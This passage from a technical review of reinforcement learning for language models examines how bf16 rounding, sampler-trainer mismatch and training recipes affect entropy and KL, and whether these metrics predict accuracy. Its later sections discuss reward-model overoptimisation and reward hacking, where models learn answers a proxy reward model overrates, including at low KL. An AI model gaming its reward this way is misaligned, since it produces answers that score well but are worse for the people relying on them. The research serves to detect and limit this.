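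Most training software uses bf16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but coarse steps. The next number after 1 that it can represent is about 1.008. Petrenko and colleagues argue that this rounding pushes entropy down through the clipping rule, which depends on ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one:

1. Common software rounds both log probabilities to bf16 before it computes ρ. The errors average zero.
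2. The software then exponentiates the difference. An error of +0.03 raises ρ by 3.05%, while an error of −0.03 lowers it by only 2.96%, so ρ is slightly too high on average.
3. Tokens in good answers therefore reach the upper clip limit too early, and tokens in bad answers reach the lower limit too late.
4. Unlikely tokens in good answers gain less probability than they should, and entropy falls.

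Their formula gives an average bias of less than 0.01% for a token with a probability of 0.01. Rounding changed the clipping decision for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. It is surprising that such small errors matter, and the average bias may not fully explain why they do.

The experimental evidence is stronger. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B with DAPO on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which a model writes code to operate simulated apps, and entropy collapsed. When they kept the log probabilities in full precision and switched training to FP16, a 16-bit format with steps eight times finer than the original format's, entropy rose rapidly. Each result averages three runs. In strictly on-policy training, which uses each batch of answers for only one update, rounding the log probabilities made no measurable difference.

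The rounding had changed the model itself, so the logged entropy was correct here. But the effect of a training change on entropy can depend on the number format, which is a serious problem for using entropy as a surrogate. Widening the upper clip limit raised entropy for Yu and colleagues, but on AppWorld it did not prevent the collapse until the precision was fixed.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

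Entropy and KL are calculated from a model's token probabilities, which most reinforcement learning systems compute twice. A fast inference engine generates the answers, then separate training software recalculates the probabilities of the same tokens for the update. The results differ even when the weights are identical. One reason, according to *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), is that one program may round an intermediate result to bf16 while the other keeps it in 32 bits. Many systems also let the inference engine keep using old weights after the training software has updated them.

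Li and colleagues separate the two causes by also running the trainer with the sampler's weights:

log(trainer / sampler) = policy lag + numerical discrepancy

Policy lag is the part of the mismatch between sampler and trainer that comes from old weights, and numerical discrepancy is the part that comes from different arithmetic. In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B was trained for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. A sampler with 8-bit weights produced a constant numerical discrepancy of about 0.02 per token, while a sampler that kept its initial weights produced a policy lag that grew about a hundredfold. Without any correction, accuracy went from 8.2% to 26.4% with the 8-bit sampler and to 0.2% with the outdated one, compared with 46.5% when the sampler had neither problem.

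Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the numerical part of the mismatch to bf16. They report that FP16 made training more stable and improved results across several algorithms and model families. A finished model scored about the same on maths competitions in bf16, FP16 and 32-bit precision, so the harm from bf16's lower precision seems to occur during training.

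The usual check on the gap between sampler and trainer can miss a much larger gap. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied systems that keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits and send the sampler a copy rounded to bf16. Most updates are smaller than half the spacing between adjacent bf16 values, so rounding removes them from the sampler's copy until enough accumulate to change the rounded value. On Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4–0.5% of the sampler's weights changed at each training step, and the sampler lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master copy.

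This lag didn't show up in the trainer's probabilities because the trainer calculated them from weights with the same rounding. The average size of the log ratio between trainer and sampler stayed near 0.01, while the average size of the log ratio between master and sampler grew to between 0.10 and 0.45. A team using Thinking Machines Lab's threshold of 0.01 for the KL between sampler and trainer would probably have seen nothing wrong.

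When a run keeps a rounded copy and a master copy of the model, entropy and KL describe the rounded copy, and the saved master copy can be a very different model. At one point in a run on programming problems, the rounded copy solved 59.8% of the test problems and the master copy 9.1%. Gao and Gao fixed the lag between the copies by making the rounding correct on average and training on the rounded copy. Over 25 pairs of runs, this raised final accuracy by 6.1 points on average, but it hurt on one task, where the lag had kept the model from settling too early on answers without reasoning. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, and several comparisons had only one seed.

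The mismatch can also be a useful signal. Li and colleagues use it to calculate an effective sample size, as a share of the batch:

effective sample size = 1 / mean(ρ²)

Here ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability under the sampler's weights. If every ratio is 1, the effective sample size is 100%. It falls to 50% if one token in a hundred has become eleven times as likely and the rest have become slightly less likely. On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size fell below 50% at step 11, exactly when the run began to diverge from runs with an up-to-date sampler.

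They then built a method that updates the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below 50%. It reached 51.9% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for a sampler that was always up to date. Without those updates, two of the three runs ended below the starting model's accuracy.

KL did not reveal either of these collapses, because Li and colleagues measured it on text from the outdated sampler. The collapsed models wrote answers of only about 26 tokens, yet their KL on the sampler's text stayed in the normal range. In the models' own answers, about 90% of the KL from the starting model came from tokens to which that model had given a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14% before the collapse. The study had only three short runs per method on one puzzle, so neither 50% nor 90% is an established threshold, but the text on which a team measures KL clearly matters.

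### What to report with a value

For another team to use a value or threshold, it needs to know:

- **For KL:** which two models the number compares, in which direction, by which formula, and whether it is per token or per answer.
- **For entropy:** whether it concerns tokens or final results, the temperature, whether the software applies the temperature first, and the typical length of an answer.
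- **For reward variance:** the group size, whether the spread is within groups or across the batch, and whether the formula divides by *n* or *n* − 1. For rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the standard deviation is 0.43 with *n* and 0.5 with *n* − 1.
- **For KL and entropy alike:** the prompts, which model wrote the text, the number formats of the sampler and trainer, how often the sampler gets new weights, and which copy of the weights the number describes.

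Two teams could also calibrate their software by measuring the same public models on the same prompts. If one team logs a KL of 0.02 and the other 0.05, they can't share a threshold until they find out why. Agreement on finished models would not rule out differences that build up during training, such as the rounding lag. To find those, both teams would have to run the same training recipe with several seeds and compare the curves.

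## When does policy entropy predict how good the model will become?

Even researchers who measure entropy the same way disagree about which direction it should move. Some find that accuracy rises as entropy falls, while others find that the runs that keep the most entropy finish with the highest accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites studies on both sides and asks whether entropy directly affects performance at all. Much of the disagreement arises because the first group mostly compares successive checkpoints of one run, while the second compares runs with different training recipes.

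### Why training lowers entropy

Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely. If those tokens were already likely, the model becomes more certain and entropy falls. If they were unlikely, the probabilities even out and entropy rises. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula for the effect of one small update:

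change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π, A)

Here π is a token's probability, A is its advantage and η is the step size. The covariance covers every token the model could write next, weighted by probability. This version assumes an update that adds η × A to each token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Ordinary policy-gradient updates also multiply η × A by π, which changes the numbers in the example below but not their signs.

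Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so entropy is 0.802. The right token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the advantage is the reward minus its expected value, and η is 0.1. If the likeliest token is right, the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. They average zero, so the covariance is just the average of log π × A:

0.7 × (−0.357) × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−1.609) × (−0.7) + 0.1 × (−2.303) × (−0.7) = 0.312

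| Probability of the right token | Covariance | Predicted change in entropy | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.312 | −0.031 | −0.032 |
| 0.2 | −0.162 | +0.016 | +0.016 |
| 0.1 | −0.150 | +0.015 | +0.015 |

Entropy rises in two of the three cases, but if the model is well calibrated, the 0.7 token will be right 70% of the time, so the average change is 0.7 × (−0.031) + 0.2 × 0.016 + 0.1 × 0.015 = −0.017. Petrenko and colleagues likewise argue that a real model whose confidence already matches the reward will tend to lose entropy under any policy-gradient method. A steep early fall in entropy may therefore reflect how good the starting model was as much as the training recipe.

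The formula predicts entropy changes well in practice. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, applied it to 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 runs. It predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of them and accounted for 94% of the variation in the changes. Most of the effect comes from very few tokens. Cui and colleagues calculated each token's contribution to the covariance at the first step of a run. The average was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

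Entropy also changes for reasons that have little to do with learning. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that clipping can change entropy even when rewards are random. Under the proof's assumptions, the limit on tokens from bad answers raises entropy and the limit on tokens from good answers lowers it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that taking more learning steps on each batch made entropy fall faster with the usual clip limits and rise faster with a wider upper limit, but average accuracy on maths tests improved by less than a point. Less varied training problems also lowered entropy, yet a model trained on 616 problems did about as well as one trained on 17,000.

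### Accuracy and entropy within one run

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and programming. They did not use an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. In every run entropy fell towards zero while validation accuracy rose and then levelled off. One equation fitted the relation between the two:

accuracy = −*a* × exp(entropy) + *b*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(0) = 1, accuracy can't exceed *b* − *a* if the equation keeps holding. For example, suppose entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while accuracy rises from 30% to 42%. Then *a* is 12 / (1.822 − 1.350) = 25.4, *b* is 76.3 and the ceiling is 50.9%. By the time entropy reaches 0.1, accuracy should be 48.2%, leaving less than 3 points to gain.

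Two constants were enough to fit more than 200 points per curve, but entropy and accuracy both change quickly and then flatten. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain. A smooth function will usually fit the relationship between two quantities that change this way, whether or not one causes the other.

The forecasts are better evidence. Cui and colleagues fitted the constants for the Qwen2.5 models on the first 36 steps and predicted the next 200. Their typical error for final accuracy was 0.5 points in maths and 1.9 in programming. The constants also changed smoothly with model size, so small models could help predict the results of larger ones. But the method needs accuracy measurements from those first 36 steps, so entropy supplements accuracy rather than replacing it. The natural baseline would be a forecast from the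 early accuracy curve alone.

Cui and colleagues interpret the curve as a trade, in which the model spends entropy to buy accuracy. There is a less dramatic explanation for at least part of it. Yu, Li and Wu point out that average token entropy combines two averages:

entropy = (share of answers right) × (entropy of right answers) + (share wrong) × (entropy of wrong answers)

Wrong answers usually have higher entropy than right ones. In a comparison restricted to problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, this was true of all 12 trained models, and the difference was clear in ten. Suppose right answers have an entropy of 0.2, wrong ones have 0.4, and the model solves half its problems, so the average is 0.3. If the model learns to solve 80%, the average drops to 0.24, even though its right answers are as varied as before. The average would also drop to 0.24 if the model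 still solved half its problems but the entropy of its right answers fell to 0.08. A drop in average entropy therefore can't show whether the model learned to solve more problems or only lost variety in its right answers.

The relationship between entropy and performance probably changes during a run. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that early gains came with falling entropy in wrong answers, while later gains depended on reinforcing tokens the model was still uncertain about.

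### Comparing recipes

Cui and colleagues trained one model separately with GRPO and two other algorithms, and got the same curve each time. All three algorithms let entropy collapse, and the equation failed once the researchers intervened to prevent the collapse, so the matching curves don't establish that the equation can compare recipes.

Two interventions, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, target the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov randomly selects some of them, about 2 in every 10,000 tokens overall, and excludes them from the update. KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of the top 0.2% or 0.02%, depending on the model. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level at which it flattened out under plain GRPO. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks was also higher than under plain GRPO, at 40.6% against 38.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and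 52.2% against 45.8% for a 32-billion one, although the equation predicts lower accuracy when entropy is higher.

Other ways of keeping entropy up did not help. A tuned entropy bonus held it steady but did not beat the other settings, and a penalty on KL from the starting model also held it steady but reduced accuracy. Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the entropy they set and performance. Performance depended on how a recipe kept entropy up, which violates Prentice's last condition.

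Petrenko and colleagues nevertheless argue that more entropy during training leads to higher accuracy. They plot each checkpoint's test accuracy against its cumulative entropy, the sum of the entropy at every step so far. The correlation is positive, but cumulative entropy can only grow. A run with a constant entropy of 0.3 has accumulated 30 after 100 steps and 60 after 200. If accuracy also improves over those steps, it will correlate with cumulative entropy even though entropy itself never changed.

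Comparing runs after the same number of steps removes this problem, because cumulative entropy is then average entropy multiplied by a constant. Some of the effect remains in these comparisons. In the training curves for an 8-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, where the model operates simulated apps, the algorithms whose entropy collapsed early did much worse than those that kept it steady.

Petrenko and colleagues' results for individual recipes allow another check. They list the change in entropy between the starting model and the best checkpoint, which doesn't automatically grow with time. Across eight recipes on AppWorld, the rank correlation between this change and the score on the standard test was 0.77 for the 8-billion model and 0.66 for a 32-billion one. On the AIME maths competition, the 32-billion model gave the opposite result:

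| Recipe (32-billion model) | AppWorld: change in entropy | AppWorld score | AIME: change in entropy | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | −36% | 77% | +28% | 53% |
| GRPO | −57% | 67% | +40% | 51% |
| REPO-R | +7% | 73% | +117% | 49% |
| ADAPO | +102% | 78% | +198% | 46% |
| DAPO | +298% | 73% | +519% | 43% |

RLOO resembles GRPO but uses each batch for a single update. REPO-R is GRPO with larger rewards for unlikely correct tokens and smaller penalties for unlikely incorrect ones. ADAPO is DAPO with an upper clip limit that varies between 0.2 and 0.32 to keep entropy near its starting level.

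On AIME, the more entropy a recipe added, the worse it scored. All five recipes fit this pattern, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times, and the order was the same on the 2025 competition. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the models had already been heavily optimised for AIME by their makers, so there was little left to discover, whereas AppWorld required new skills. They also limited AIME answers to 4,096 tokens, which may have favoured models that settled on one concise method.

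The interventions suggest that both too little and too much entropy do harm. On AppWorld, entropy fell by more than half under GRPO, and adding entropy control (REPO-R) raised the score by 6 points. Entropy roughly quadrupled under DAPO, and ADAPO, which limits that growth, scored 5 points higher. Choosing the method with higher entropy would therefore have picked the better one in the first case and the worse one in the second. Entropy may not explain all of REPO-R's gain, because REPO-R also changes which tokens the model learns from. Adding a plain entropy bonus to GRPO instead left entropy higher than REPO-R did but raised the score by only 4 points. Each result averages three runs, so gaps of a few points are uncertain.

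Another AppWorld result supports using entropy as a guide. With the older Qwen 2.5, RLOO's entropy collapsed and its average score was 72%, against 75% for LOOP (a close relative of GRPO). With the newer Qwen 3 models, RLOO kept more entropy than LOOP and scored higher. A team moving to Qwen 3 would therefore have chosen better by comparing the two algorithms' entropy than by reusing the one that had won on Qwen 2.5.

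*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* has the largest comparison of recipes, listing 19 versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all trained on maths, with entropies from 0.015 to 0.88. They share a starting model, so differences in their scores reflect the recipes and chance. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy on maths benchmarks is −0.06. However, all 19 scored between 42.2% and 45.7%, so variation between seeds could hide a modest correlation.

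Outside maths, the relation was stronger, but its direction depended on the task. In the study, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on programming problems and +0.63 on following instructions. A team using entropy as a stand-in for general ability would have to decide which of these tasks mattered more.

Yu, Li and Wu also found no stable order when they compared six algorithms at two model sizes. With GTPO, entropy fell close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the smaller model still solved 61% of the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 61% to 65% for the other five algorithms. They ran each recipe with only one seed, and some test sets had only 30 or 40 problems, so many of their rankings could easily change in a second run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up but accuracy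 repeatedly rose and fell.

### Entropy as a sign of lost exploration

Entropy better predicts pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Across the 19 versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rank correlation between entropy and pass@64 on maths benchmarks is 0.72.

Most of that correlation comes from the models whose entropy had collapsed. The six with entropy below 0.05 averaged 70.0% on pass@64, and the other 13 averaged 73.3%. Among those 13, the correlation drops to 0.34. So very low entropy is a reasonable sign that a model has lost some of its ability to find alternative solutions, but 0.5 isn't much more reassuring than 0.2.

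GTPO fits this pattern. Its single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 was ordinary, but its pass@64 with the smaller model was 85.6%, compared with at least 91.2% for every other algorithm and 92.8% for the starting model. Yu, Li and Wu also had a language model sort correct solutions by mathematical strategy, and checked the sorting against human judgements. All the trained models spread their solutions over fewer strategies than the starting model, and GTPO reduced the spread most at both model sizes. Algorithms that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, though the comparison included only five or six algorithms per size.

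*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* likewise found that models with lower entropy gave less diverse answers. This is partly true by definition, although token entropy also reflects mere differences in wording.

Lost exploration may also hurt later training. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on AIME and then AppWorld, and also in the reverse order. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO learned much less in the second stage than models trained with DAPO or REPO-R. GRPO also scored lowest of the three on AppWorld without an earlier stage, so part of the gap may come from the algorithm. Even so, a team that plans further training has a reason to track entropy, since current accuracy would not reveal this effect.

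Entropy collapse also comes with overconfidence. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. A negative entropy bonus, which pushes entropy down, made the overconfidence worse, while two sizes of positive bonus progressively reduced it. Varying the bonus in steps provides stronger evidence than a correlation.

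The result involves some double counting, because the average log probability that a model gives its own tokens is its entropy with the sign reversed. As both averages approach zero, the gap between them must shrink too. A team needs to know whether the model still ranks right answers above wrong ones, and Yu, Li and Wu's comparison of the two suggests that most trained models do. They failed to establish a difference only in the two GTPO models, whose entropy had fallen almost to zero.

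### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Deliberately lowering entropy can raise accuracy, so falling entropy does not merely accompany better reasoning. Petrenko and colleagues cite studies that improved models without an answer key, by training them to minimise entropy or to agree with their own most common answer.

A small calculation shows how this can work and when it fails. Suppose a model chooses among three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward for each answer is the log of its own probability. With the kind of update described earlier, each step raises all three probabilities to a power slightly above 1 and rescales them to add up to 1. Repeated steps amount to a higher power:

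| Power | Entropy over answers | Accuracy if the likeliest answer is right | Accuracy if the second likeliest is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 1.03 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 66% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 92% | 7% |

Entropy is the same in both accuracy columns. If 60% of problems are of the first kind and 40% of the second, overall accuracy rises from 42% to 58% but cannot exceed 60%, because the reward contains no information about which answers are right. The chance of solving a problem of the second kind in eight attempts drops from 94% to 45%. Petrenko and colleagues describe the same pattern in the published work, where sharpening a model's existing preferences can help single attempts but harms pass@k.

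The usefulness of confidence as a reward therefore depends on how often the model's most likely answer is right. The gains should be largest on problems the model can already partly solve. But if the most likely answer is right on only 20% of problems and the second most likely is right on the rest, the same training lowers accuracy from 34% to 32% at a power of 2, and to 24% at a power of 5.

A model can also become confident without settling on any answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, which improved accuracy without labels by using a measure of the model's own confidence as the reward. The paper warns against rewarding low entropy alone, because repetitive text also has low entropy and the model may get stuck in a loop. In the paper's experiments, Intuitor was much more robust than minimising entropy.

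Small differences in how a reward measures confidence seem to matter a lot. When the same researchers rewarded the average log probability per token, answers became too long and performance fell, probably because predictable filler raises the average, just as copying out the problem lowers average entropy. Once a model pads its answers this way, entropy keeps falling but no longer tracks the sharpening that produced the earlier gains.

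A method can also lower entropy unintentionally. Entropy-Adv adds an entropy term to the advantage to encourage exploration, but in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* it made entropy collapse worse, leaving an entropy of 0.017. It still had the second-highest maths accuracy of the 19 recipes, at 45.5%, but the fourth-lowest pass@64.

### Entropy as something to control

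Researchers now have many ways to hold entropy near a target. *EntroPIC* (2025) uses proportional-integral control, which responds to both the current gap between entropy and its target and the gaps accumulated so far. Tokens with positive advantages cause most of the collapse, so *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reduces their weight by 0.05 whenever entropy is below 0.2 and increases it by the same amount otherwise. This recipe had the highest maths accuracy of the 19 tested, at 45.7%, but the GRPO run it was meant to improve reached 45.0%, and the difference could be noise.

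The same study gives a rare comparison of different settings of a single control. It used the adaptive bonus from the Skywork project to impose two entropy floors, the higher one equal to the starting model's entropy:

| Floor | Entropy | Maths accuracy | Maths pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |

Pass@64 rose with each increase in entropy, while accuracy fell and then recovered. Each setting had only one model, so the dip in accuracy may be due to chance. But the run with the higher floor kept improving on AIME 2024 while its entropy stayed near the starting value, so accuracy can improve without a fall in entropy.

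Nobody has found an entropy target that works across models and tasks. Cui and colleagues leave open whether an ideal value exists, and the AppWorld and AIME results suggest that it would differ between tasks even for the same model. An entropy floor makes most sense for a team that samples many answers per problem or plans to train the model further. A team that cares only about single-attempt accuracy has less reason to set one, and would need to compare several floors by measuring accuracy directly.

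Entropy control also doesn't guarantee a stable run. In Yu, Li and Wu's experiments, the larger model trained with Clip-Cov solved 60.8% of MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown to the length limit, and almost none still contained a final answer in the required format. By then nearly every attempt was failing, so most updates had no reward differences to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely excluded any tokens.

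## When does KL show that a reward has been optimised too far?

In most of the entropy experiments, the reward was trustworthy because a program could check whether an answer was right. A reward model is less reliable. Training against one can lead to overoptimisation, in which the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores too highly, so the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

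A reward model learns from comparisons between answers that an earlier model wrote, so it should be most accurate on similar answers. A high KL means that the model being trained now writes different answers, so teams treat it as a sign of overoptimisation. To set a KL threshold, a team needs to know how gold reward changes with KL and whether that relation holds when the training recipe changes.

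### The rise and fall of gold reward

Asking people to judge answers at every stage of many training runs would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the gold reward. They used those scores to label the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

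Gold reward rose at first and later fell. If *d* is the square root of KL, and the starting model's gold reward counts as zero, the curves fit

gold reward = *d* (α − β log *d*)

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The slope of this curve is α − β log *d* − β, so gold reward peaks where

log *d* = α/β − 1

and its height there is β*d*. Here are the values for two invented reward models, both with α = 0.6:

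| KL | *d* | Gold reward if β = 0.2 | Gold reward if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.09 | 0.82 (peak) |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 1.48 (peak) | 0 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 1.22 | −1.83 |

At a KL of 54.6, one model is at its best and the other has lost everything it gained. The example follows the pattern Gao and colleagues found, in which α was nearly the same across proxy sizes and β was smaller for larger proxies.

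They chose the formula after trying several on their data, and it can't be right near a KL of zero, where its slope is infinite. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula also fitted three methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the hump is better established than the exact formula.

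### Changing only the penalty

Gao and colleagues also trained models with different KL penalties, keeping the policy and the reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, gold reward was the same whatever the penalty, even with none. A larger penalty made KL level off sooner, and gold reward levelled off with it, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

Among models with the same KL, the penalty made no measurable difference to gold reward, which comes close to meeting Prentice's last condition. A team that had once measured how gold reward changes with KL could therefore use KL to choose a penalty. It would need to know where gold reward peaks, because lowering KL raises gold reward in a model that is past the peak but reduces it in one that hasn't reached it.

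Proxy reward would have been a worse guide than KL. At a given KL, the penalised models had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised ones, with no measurable improvement in gold reward. Proxy reward is gold reward plus the proxy's error, so if gold reward was the same, the extra proxy reward was error. A plausible reason is that the penalty discourages every change in the model's probabilities, including changes that don't raise proxy reward. The model therefore makes fewer of those changes and can favour high-scoring answers more strongly at the same KL. Once there are no real improvements left to make, the answers with even higher scores may mostly be ones the proxy overrates.

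Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of KL, but it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they didn't know why. It would be risky to assume that a KL penalty always works like early stopping.

### Changing the reward model or the method

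Better reward models change how gold reward varies with KL. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced gold reward. They then trained five reward models from different seeds and used the lowest of the five scores, so an answer earned a high reward only if all five models scored it highly. A coefficient of 0.01 was then enough to prevent overoptimisation, with no notable loss of gold reward.

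The optimisation method matters as well. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the model's weights alone, draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL is

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and only 10 for 60,000. PPO runs can pass 100. Best-of-*n* chooses among answers that the starting model already writes, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last, and without a penalty KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to improve gold reward and to damage it. They concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a reward. Some changes to a model raise KL without affecting either reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

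Two reinforcement learning algorithms with similar curves of reward against KL may still produce answers of different quality. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with a new algorithm at several penalties. Both reached similar reward-model scores at similar KL, but a language model judge preferred the new algorithm's answers more often at every penalty. This evidence is weak because the comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset.

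A KL threshold might still hold when the size of the policy changes. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger one started out better and gained less. Rafailov and colleagues found that size did matter in methods without a separate reward model. The smallest of their three models started to overoptimise almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it. The two results are compatible if the peak depends mainly on the reward model, because in those methods the policy acts as its own reward model and changing its size changes both.

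The evidence therefore supports a KL threshold only when the algorithm, reward model and starting point stay fixed and the team changes how long or how strongly it optimises, for example by stopping sooner or adjusting the penalty coefficient. After a change of reward model or algorithm, the team needs a new curve, made by having people or a more trusted judge score checkpoints at several values of KL.

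Retraining the reward model partway through a run also changes the curve. If a team trains in *k* equal stages with a fresh reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula gains a term:

gold reward = *d* (α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

With *k* stages, the peak comes at *k* times the distance, or *k*² times the KL. For two stages, the single-stage KL threshold would therefore be four times too low. This prediction assumes that each reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up across stages, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

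Predicting the new peak from the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons would take less work. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that accuracy can be misleading. They trained story-writing models on the choices of smaller judges and rated the stories with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered at once, but the latter produced the better peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

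In one comparison, with judges and writers of 4 billion parameters, the writers' Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses, peaked at 961 and 803. The writer trained by the reasoning judge then fell to 501. The two kinds of judge had different training, which may be why their accuracy didn't predict which would train the better writer. But even among checkpoints of a single reasoning judge, some less accurate ones trained better writers.

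### How much KL can the preference data support?

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how much more from a simple model:

1. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of all answers suit a given prompt.
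2. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest.
3. The best of *N* draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log *N*) above the mean.
4. Separately, a policy with a KL of *K* can gain at most σ√(2*K*), however much data it has.

Together these limit the average gain in gold reward to

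σ √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

Once *K* exceeds the second term, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit but does give the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling a large dataset adds about 0.69 to the budget, and multiplying it by 500 adds about 6.2. Nobody knows *p* for a real dataset, so the formula shows how a budget should grow but doesn't give a starting value.

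To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 preferences from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log *M*) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √*M*. Plain log *M* reached 99.0%, so the growth is clearly slow but its exact form is less certain.

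These experiments measured how the peak grows with data, but the rule for the KL budget is still supported only by the theory. Aouad and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to high-scoring samples, but they didn't train a policy. Since reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-*n*, having 500 times the data doesn't justify adding 6.2 to a team's KL threshold for PPO.

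### Good models far from the starting point

If overoptimisation comes from answers that the reward model overrates, correcting those scores should make a high KL less dangerous. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, add a stage of reward-model training to do this. They repeatedly draw 64 answers to a prompt, find the one with the highest reward, and lower its score relative to that of an ordinary answer. Overrated answers often have the highest reward, so their scores should fall most. The reward model must also keep predicting the original preference data, which stops it from lowering the score of every good answer.

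They then trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The starting model's summaries won 25.6% of the time.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Final KL | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 9.2 | 40.2% |
| Ordinary | No | 192.6 | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 11.6 | 36.0% |
| Pessimistic | No | 114.0 | 40.8% |

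Removing the penalty raised KL by more than 100 with both reward models. The win rate fell by 33 points with the ordinary model and rose by almost 5 with the pessimistic one. A team that had seen only the first two rows might have set a KL limit of 50, which would have excluded the model with the highest win rate in the table.

The difference between 40.8% and 40.2% is too small to show that the pessimistic method is better. Xu and colleagues also didn't report the ordinary reward model's result at a KL of 114, which may not have been as bad as its result at 192.6. But the last row still shows that a high KL doesn't always mean a bad model.

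### Reward hacking at a small KL

A low KL can be misleading too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in some circumstances a model can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, without its answers getting any better.

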